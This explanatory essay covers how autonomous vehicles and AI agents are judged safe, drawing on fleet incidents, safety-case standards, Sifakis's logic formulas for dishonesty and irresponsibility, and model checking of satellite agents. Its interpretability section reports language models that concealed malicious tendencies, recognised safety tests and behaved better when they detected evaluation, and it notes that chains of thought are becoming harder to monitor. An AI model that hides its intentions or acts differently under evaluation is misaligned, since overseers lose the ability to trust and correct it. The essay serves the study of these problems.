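On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions across the city and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as an all-way stop but sometimes send a request for confirmation to a remote employee. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests came in at once that the replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

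A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each meet a dark junction every five minutes, ask for help at one in ten, and need one minute of an employee's time per request. They make 1,200 requests an hour, enough to keep 20 employees continuously busy. On a normal day the same fleet might need one or two. Each car is as reliable as before, but they all need help from the same limited staff.

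The formula *n* ≈ 3/*r* fits such events poorly because it treats failures as independent. Millions of miles with working traffic lights provide almost no evidence about how cars behave in a city-wide power cut. A thousand cars in the same power cut count as only one observation.

Other fleets have failed in similar ways. In August 2023, about ten cars belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked the streets. Cruise blamed an overloaded mobile network near a music festival. By then, the city's fire department had recorded more than 50 incidents that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. In March 2026, a driverless Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

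In model checking terms, most of these are liveness failures. A stationary car has hit nobody, so it satisfies the safety property, but neither it nor the ambulance makes progress. Crash statistics omit such an event, even if a patient dies because of the delay. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations that plays down unusual cases and traffic jams. Sifakis also raised blocked emergency vehicles in his interview and said that cars need a "social intelligence" to coordinate with others.

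Shared software can also repeat a dangerous mistake across a whole fleet. Austin's school district recorded at least 19 cases in the autumn of 2025 in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, including some after Waymo had updated the software. Waymo recalled its software that December. But one successful correction reaches every car in a fleet, which is hardly possible with human drivers.

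### Safety cases and standards

Waymo uses a safety case, not crash statistics, to decide whether new software is ready. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "the car does not run into stationary vehicles", and divides it into smaller claims about the sensors, the driving policy and the brakes. Each smaller claim needs evidence, which may be a proof, a laboratory measurement or a set of tests. Field data, including crash statistics, comes after the decision and shows whether the argument was right.

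A company may also act before crash figures change. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its motorway service because of problems at construction sites, although *Data* notes that federal records showed no such incidents involving its cars in Phoenix.

Two standards guide much of this work. UL 4600, first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. It includes long lists of hazards to consider and requires independent assessment, but sets no maximum crash rate. It also requires companies to choose indicators that show when a claim no longer holds. For the claim about stationary vehicles, an indicator could be how often the car detects one too late to brake gently. Late detections happen far more often than crashes, so they give an earlier warning.

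ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example when a camera works as designed but low sun hides a lorry. Under the standard, engineers reduce the known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. They still have to answer Sifakis's question of how to tell when the search has covered enough.

### Who decides that a car is safe?

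In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. No federal agency approves an autopilot before release, though regulators can investigate and order recalls. Some states, such as California, require permits.

Japan and most of Europe follow a 1958 UN agreement under which a government authority approves each type of vehicle. A UN regulation for automated lane-keeping on motorways has been in force since 2021. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it to the UN's vehicle-regulation forum for adoption. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and reporting after release. The forum prepared a parallel text under a 1998 agreement, which also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Countries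 could therefore share technical requirements but still differ on who checks that vehicles meet them.

Sifakis told 吴 that it is "unacceptable" for a system's developers to judge whether it is safe. He wants independent regulators and rejects assessment bodies set up by AI companies. He holds developers responsible for any harm their system does, however unpredictable its behaviour was, but he does not favour slowing technical progress to make AI safe.

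Manufacturers can reply that they know their systems best, that outside experts are scarce, and that requiring full approval of every monthly update would delay safety improvements. Cruise's history weakens the case for trusting them. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators.

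Independent checking of crash rates would take fairly little effort. The IIHS could do it because Waymo volunteered its mileage, but federal rules require companies to report only crashes, not miles. Even with Waymo's data, the institute's president, David Harkey, said that the current system "isn't good enough" for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. If companies had to report driverless miles by city and software version, outsiders could repeat the calculation for every company and notice when an update raised the crash rate. To judge a new version before it carries passengers, they would also need access to the safety case, including test results and incidents that did not lead to crashes.

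## Examining what an agent knows and why it acts

Crash records and test results show what a system did, but Sifakis argues in his September 2026 paper that trust in an agent also depends on how it decides. He calls a property *behavioural* if an observer can judge it from inputs and outputs alone. Avoiding collisions, keeping out unauthorised users and answering quickly are behavioural, as are all the essential properties of traditional systems. A *cognitive* property depends on what the agent knows and how it uses that knowledge. Honesty is cognitive because a false statement may be a lie or a mistake.

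Sifakis thinks much of the writing on "ethical AI" confuses safety with ethics. He cites a fatal accident in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise an oncoming truck. He counts this as a safety failure because the car made no moral choice. Otherwise, he says, one could call a scheduler unethical for giving a task too little processor time. He is equally sceptical of tests that put a simulated car in a moral dilemma. If the car swerves towards one person instead of five, the choice may be random, and the autopilot may not have registered that it had an alternative.

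### A knowledge base and three modules

According to Sifakis, an agent can have cognitive properties only if its architecture makes its knowledge accessible. His reference architecture therefore centres on a knowledge base, which three modules read and update. The knowledge base stores the agent's model of the world and of its own state, its goals and abilities, norms such as traffic rules, and a value system that assigns positive or negative values to outcomes.

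The *perception module* checks sensor data against what the agent already knows. For example, a traffic light should be at a plausible distance and near a junction. This check might have caught the error when an autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow light.

The *reactive module* responds to changes in the surroundings. It looks ahead, selects the goals that apply and makes a plan, but carries out only the first action before starting again from the new situation.

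The *proactive module* monitors the agent itself. If a car's battery falls below 15 per cent, the module lists possible remedies, such as charging at station A or B, or returning to base. It removes those that are out of reach or against the rules, chooses the best of the rest and passes it to the reactive module as a new goal.

Sifakis, Li and colleagues, including co-authors at Huawei, had already proposed a similar design for telecom networks in *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025). Engineers currently write and review the scripts that change a network's configuration, and their mistakes can cause outages. The proposed agent would take over most of this work. It has seven modules, including one for communicating with other agents and one for communicating with human engineers, who can take control at any time. If ageing equipment slows the network down, the agent looks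 up possible remedies, rejects those that regulations or technical limits rule out, and compares the costs and benefits of the others.

The architecture specifies functions but not how to build them. A neural network that does the planning may rely on patterns in its weights instead of the entries in the knowledge base. Reading the knowledge base therefore explains an agent's action only if engineers have shown that its decisions depend on those entries.

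### Dishonesty and irresponsibility as formulas

Sifakis borrows notation from agent logics, which extend ordinary logic with operators for knowledge and permission. An agent *x* is dishonest if

says(*x*, *p*) ∧ knows(*x*, ¬*p*),

which means that it asserts *p* while knowing that *p* is false. In an agent with a knowledge base, "knows" can simply mean that the base contains the fact or that the agent can derive it from what is stored.

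Suppose a warehouse robot reports that shelf 12 is empty when the shelf actually holds a box.

| What the knowledge base contains | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Shelf 12 holds a box" | Dishonest |
| "Shelf 12 is empty", because the camera missed the box | Mistaken |
| Nothing about shelf 12 | Not dishonest by the formula, although the report has no basis |

A test that considers only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish these cases. Three robots with these knowledge bases could all follow a fixed rule that produces the same report whatever they know. They would respond identically to every input, so the test would have to give all three the same verdict. Only the first robot is dishonest, so that verdict would be wrong for at least one of them.

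An agent's actions usually depend on what it knows, so further observation can help show what that is. If the robot drives straight to shelf 12 when someone orders the box, it probably knew the box was there. But it may have learned this after making the report.

The example also shows a weakness in the formula, which counts the first robot as dishonest even though the robot's knowledge had no influence on its report. Sifakis's description of cognitive properties includes how the agent uses its knowledge, which suggests adding a condition about what caused the statement. His text, but not his formula, also requires a liar to have a norm against knowingly asserting falsehoods. Adding this requirement to the formula would avoid classifying a chatbot as dishonest for writing a story on request.

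Another problem is that, in the standard logic of knowledge, an agent can know only what is true. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that shelf 12 holds a box and tries to deceive by reporting that the shelf is empty. The report is true, so the formula does not count the robot as dishonest. Replacing "knows" with "believes" would fix this.

The formula for irresponsible action is similar:

does(*x*, *a*) ∧ knows(*x*, ¬right(*x*, do(*x*, *a*), *N*)).

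Here *N* is the set of norms in the agent's knowledge base, and "right" is true only if those norms permit *x* to do *a*. The agent acts irresponsibly if it does something it knows its norms forbid, as when a car drives through a red light.

| What the knowledge base contains | Irresponsible? | What engineers need to repair |
|---|---|---|
| The light is red, and crossing on red is forbidden | Yes | How the agent weighs norms against other goals |
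| The light is green, and crossing on red is forbidden | No | Perception |
| The light is red, but there is no rule about red lights | No | The stored norms |

A camera at the junction would record the same offence each time. The first case is possible because the architecture treats norms as rules an agent can break. If the car's value system assigns a high enough value to arriving early and a low enough cost to a fine, the car may decide to cross.

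The third case shows how easily the formula excuses an agent. Sifakis states that an agent is not responsible for a forbidden act if it does not know the act is forbidden. Human drivers usually cannot avoid a fine by saying they never learned the rule. Under the formula, a developer could make an agent incapable of irresponsibility by leaving its set of norms empty.

### Tasks whose correct output a formula can define

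Both formulas concern an agent's inner workings, but for some systems even the output is hard to judge correct or incorrect. Sifakis calls a system *technical* if a predicate, a formula that is either true or false, defines the correct output for each input. A braking controller is technical because a program can calculate whether the car stopped within its free space. A *non-technical* system, of which his main example is a large language model, has inputs or outputs that require interpretation, such as images or language. No formal rule leads from "What is the capital of France?" to "Paris", although people can check such a fact without dispute. Whether an answer is fair or unbiased depends on who judges it, so Sifakis denies that tests of fairness have any objective value.

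Whether a system counts as technical depends on where one draws its boundary. Sifakis and colleagues listed self-driving autopilots as non-technical in 2025, while Sifakis listed them as technical in 2026. Both can be right, because an autopilot that receives distances and speeds from a simulator has numerical inputs, whereas one that receives camera images must interpret them.

A program can accept or reject a proof that a language model writes for a proof assistant, but not a letter of condolence written by the same model. The distinction would therefore be more accurate if it applied to tasks rather than whole systems. Developers could then test a language model rigorously on some of its work, even if no formula covers the rest.

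### Can a machine replace a person?

In *Testing System Intelligence*, Sifakis uses a success criterion of this kind to define the *replacement test*. It generalises the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, to any task. Let *C*[*S*](*t*) be what system *S* does with test case *t* in context *C*, and let *P* be the success criterion. System *S*₁ can replace *S*₂ if, for every test case *t*,

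*P*(*t*, *C*[*S*₂](*t*)) ⇒ *P*(*t*, *C*[*S*₁](*t*)).

In other words, *S*₁ must succeed wherever *S*₂ does.

Suppose a human driver fails 10 of 1,000 situations and an autopilot fails only one. The autopilot can replace the human only if the human also fails that one. It cannot if, for instance, it fails to obey a police officer's hand signals that the human would follow. This test is stricter than comparing crash rates, so Waymo's cars could greatly reduce injuries and still fail it because of a few situations that people find easy.

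The test also applies to groups. A criterion for a fleet can include the absence of congestion. Under such a criterion, Waymo's fleet would have failed when its cars blocked junctions during San Francisco's power cut.

Sifakis points out that any conversation test of limited length has a finite number of possible questions and answers. In theory, a machine could pass by looking up an acceptable answer to each question in a stored table. The table would be impossibly large in practice, but the example shows that a perfect score does not establish how a system produced its answers. The replacement test has the same limitation because it also measures only observable behavior.

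### Model checking an agent's decisions

Researchers had already verified what some belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents believe and why they act. These programs have explicit lists of beliefs, long-term goals (desires) and goals they are actively pursuing (intentions). An engineer writes their plans in advance, each with a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a series of steps.

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues checked such programs with a model checker that runs the agent's actual code. They replaced the usual safety property G ¬bad ("nothing bad ever happens") with G B ¬bad ("the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening"). Whenever the agent acted, the model checker explored every allowed combination of new sensor reports and messages, so they did not need a detailed model of the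 outside world.

Their main case study was a group of satellites flying in formation in low Earth orbit. A ground station can contact such a satellite for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so the satellite must handle many faults itself. Each satellite had thrusters in three directions, with two fuel lines per thruster, and its agent could switch lines if one broke.

| Property of a satellite's agent | States | Time |
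|---|---|---|
| With no thruster faults, if planning and manoeuvres succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| With possible faults in all three thrusters, if planning succeeds, it eventually believes it is holding its position or has a broken thruster | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| With possible faults in one thruster, if planning, manoeuvres and repairs succeed, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
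| It tells the leader that it is holding its position only if it believes this | 472 | 3 min 15 s |

The last property is a form of honesty stronger than the absence of dishonesty in Sifakis's sense. An agent with this property never reports success when it believes the opposite or has no belief either way. The proof covers every input the researchers allowed, which no set of test conversations could do.

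The team had tested the software in simulation and on laboratory hardware, but model checking revealed gaps in the agent's plans. The agent had no plan for a thruster breaking after it had abandoned the manoeuvre, or for a repaired thruster breaking again. The engineers added plans for both cases.

These proofs do not establish whether the agent's beliefs are true. If a faulty sensor reports that a satellite is in position, the satellite will believe it and send a false report. The property G B ¬bad holds even for an agent whose sensors never report danger. To draw conclusions about the real world, Dennis and colleagues add explicit assumptions about it. For example, they showed that a rescue robot will find a buried person if its sensors and motors work and the person does not move.

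Dennis and colleagues took the same approach to a car with adaptive cruise control. Other researchers had proved that cars do not collide if they accelerate only at a safe distance, and given a formula for that distance. Dennis and colleagues proved that their agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. Together, the two results guarantee safety as long as the agent's belief is correct.

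State explosion limited verification even for these small programs. With repairs included, the model became too large to check when all three thrusters could break, so the researchers allowed only one to break. They also excluded malicious agents that send conflicting messages.

Engineers still use the approach. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it because the model checker examines the code that the agent will run and, by doing so beforehand, does not slow the agent down. The paper also suggests translating the properties into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can judge whether these are the right properties to check.

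In 2023, Sifakis dismissed talk of beliefs and intentions in software as superficial, arguing that they amount to stored knowledge, possible goals and a plan. He singled out later work by Dennis and Fisher. In the satellite proofs, however, "believes" refers only to an entry in the agent's list of beliefs, so the proofs do not depend on the terminology. By 2026 his position was much closer to Dennis and Fisher's. He now says that engineers could in principle specify cognitive properties in agent logics and verify them by inspecting an agent's knowledge and reasoning.

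Sifakis's architecture would probably be harder to check than a BDI architecture. BDI agents choose from a fixed library of plans, which Sifakis criticises for limiting how well they adapt. His agent works out new plans as it goes and may learn new concepts. A model checker can explore all of a satellite's decisions partly because engineers wrote all its plans beforehand.

### Looking for knowledge inside a language model

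A language model has no list of beliefs to inspect. Sifakis writes that current AI systems do not provide access to their internal knowledge, so validating their cognitive properties seems "extremely difficult, if not impossible". But research published in July 2026 shows that some access is possible.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, *h*, and updates this list layer by layer. The final list determines the next token. The researchers measured how a small change in *h* at one layer affects the final lists at that position and later ones, then averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. The result is a table of numbers,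 *J*, for each layer. They then calculate

softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*)),

where *W* is the model's own table for turning a final list into scores for its vocabulary. "Norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" converts the scores into probabilities. The words with the highest scores are those that *h* would, on average, make the model more likely to say. Averaging over many texts separates a general readiness to mention a concept from its effect in one particular sentence.

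When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave only the count as its visible answer. The method found "halfway" and "done" inside the model, though neither word appeared in the request or the answer. In other examples, the model recognised a bug in some code and identified suspicious search results as an attempt to give it instructions covertly.

Some of the results concern honesty. In a model trained to write malicious code, the researchers used the method to find representations of the words "secretly" and "trick". In safety tests, representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" were sometimes active, a sign that the models recognised the test. When the researchers suppressed these representations, some models showed malicious tendencies that they had otherwise concealed.

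The concepts also affect what models do. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and suppressing the new concepts largely reversed the improvement. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between inner words and behaviour, and it partly addresses the concern that a system might store knowledge without using it.

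These findings contradict the claim that current AI provides no access at all, but they do not yet make it possible to evaluate knows(*x*, ¬*p*). For example, seeing that the words "shelf", "box" and "empty" are active does not show whether the model takes the shelf to be empty or full. Gurnee and colleagues describe their tool as approximate and incomplete. Its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers, and it misses much of the model's processing. A suspicious word can therefore prompt an investigation, but finding no such words does not prove that the model is honest.

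Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The chain of thought is easier to understand than a list of active words, but it is also an output, and the written reasons may differ from those that determined the answer. It may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. The satellite agent's list of beliefs, by contrast, stays readable because engineers built the agent around it.

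### Long tasks and low reliability

Sifakis also writes that today's AI agents offer only "low-reliability services", such as booking a restaurant table, and fail in the unpredictable physical world. Waymo's driverless miles are hard to reconcile with the claim about the physical world. Sifakis supports the claim about low reliability with a calculation. Language models translate questions into database queries correctly less than 90 per cent of the time, and even at 90 per cent, the chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. This assumes that errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

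Current agents can do much more than book tables. METR measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. At 50 per cent success, the length was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Tasks completed at 80 per cent success are shorter, but the UK AI Security Institute found that their length has been doubling about every four months.

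Neither success rate is high by engineering standards. An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has an 11 per cent chance of completing ten such tasks in a row, and one that succeeds half the time has a 0.1 per cent chance. If failures came at a constant rate, failing half of all 12-hour tasks would mean about 0.06 failures per hour, nearly six million times Sifakis's limit for safety-critical systems. Most failed software tasks harm nobody, so the comparison exaggerates the danger. "Low-reliability" is still a fair description of agents that work unsupervised, but the restaurant table badly understates what they can attempt.

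### What people can know about one another

One objection to Sifakis is that people also judge one another by behaviour. Driving examiners assess learners by watching them drive, and courts regularly rely on letters, payments and witnesses to decide that someone lied.

Sifakis replies that a driving test works for people because examiners can assume a lot about them, such as that they understand other drivers' intentions and can judge unforeseen situations. He adds that human thinking is more robust than a neural network, whose answer can change when a question is changed slightly. The same score can therefore justify less confidence in a machine than in a person. This is a good argument against giving machines human examinations, but not against all behavioural evidence. Engineers can run the same software thousands of times and change one detail each time, which no examiner can do with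 a person.

Sifakis himself relies on such evidence. He classes rationality as a cognitive property, which requires, among other things, that an agent that passes a hard test also pass easier ones of the same kind. He cites simulations in which autopilots failed this requirement. Their outputs alone were enough to refute the property, though outputs could not have proved it.

A more serious problem for behavioural evidence is that models recognised some tests as tests. If a system behaves better when it detects an evaluation, more evaluations of the same kind will not reveal the difference, but inspecting its internal state may. Crash records from ordinary roads avoid this problem because they record driving outside staged tests.

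### Who is responsible?

Another objection is that developers may be responsible for what an agent does, whatever the agent knows. Sifakis largely agrees. Developers choose an agent's goals, norms and values. He says punishing a machine would only mean entering negative scores in an invented value system, since a machine cannot suffer as a person can. He considers it a safety breach when an agent violates a norm that developers built it to obey.

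The irresponsibility formula therefore cannot transfer blame from a company to its car, but it can help an investigator find out what the company did wrong. In the red-light example, the cause might be faulty perception, a missing rule or a value system that gave too little weight to fines. A developer who gave the car that value system bears more responsibility than one whose camera failed in unusual light.

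Sifakis goes further and says that when trust in a system is essential, nobody should deploy it without verifying the cognitive properties that this trust requires. How demanding this requirement is depends on what others can observe. Anyone can count a robotaxi's collisions without knowing what its neural networks represent. But the leader of the satellite formation learns that the other satellites are in position only from their own reports, so it matters that they report only what they believe.
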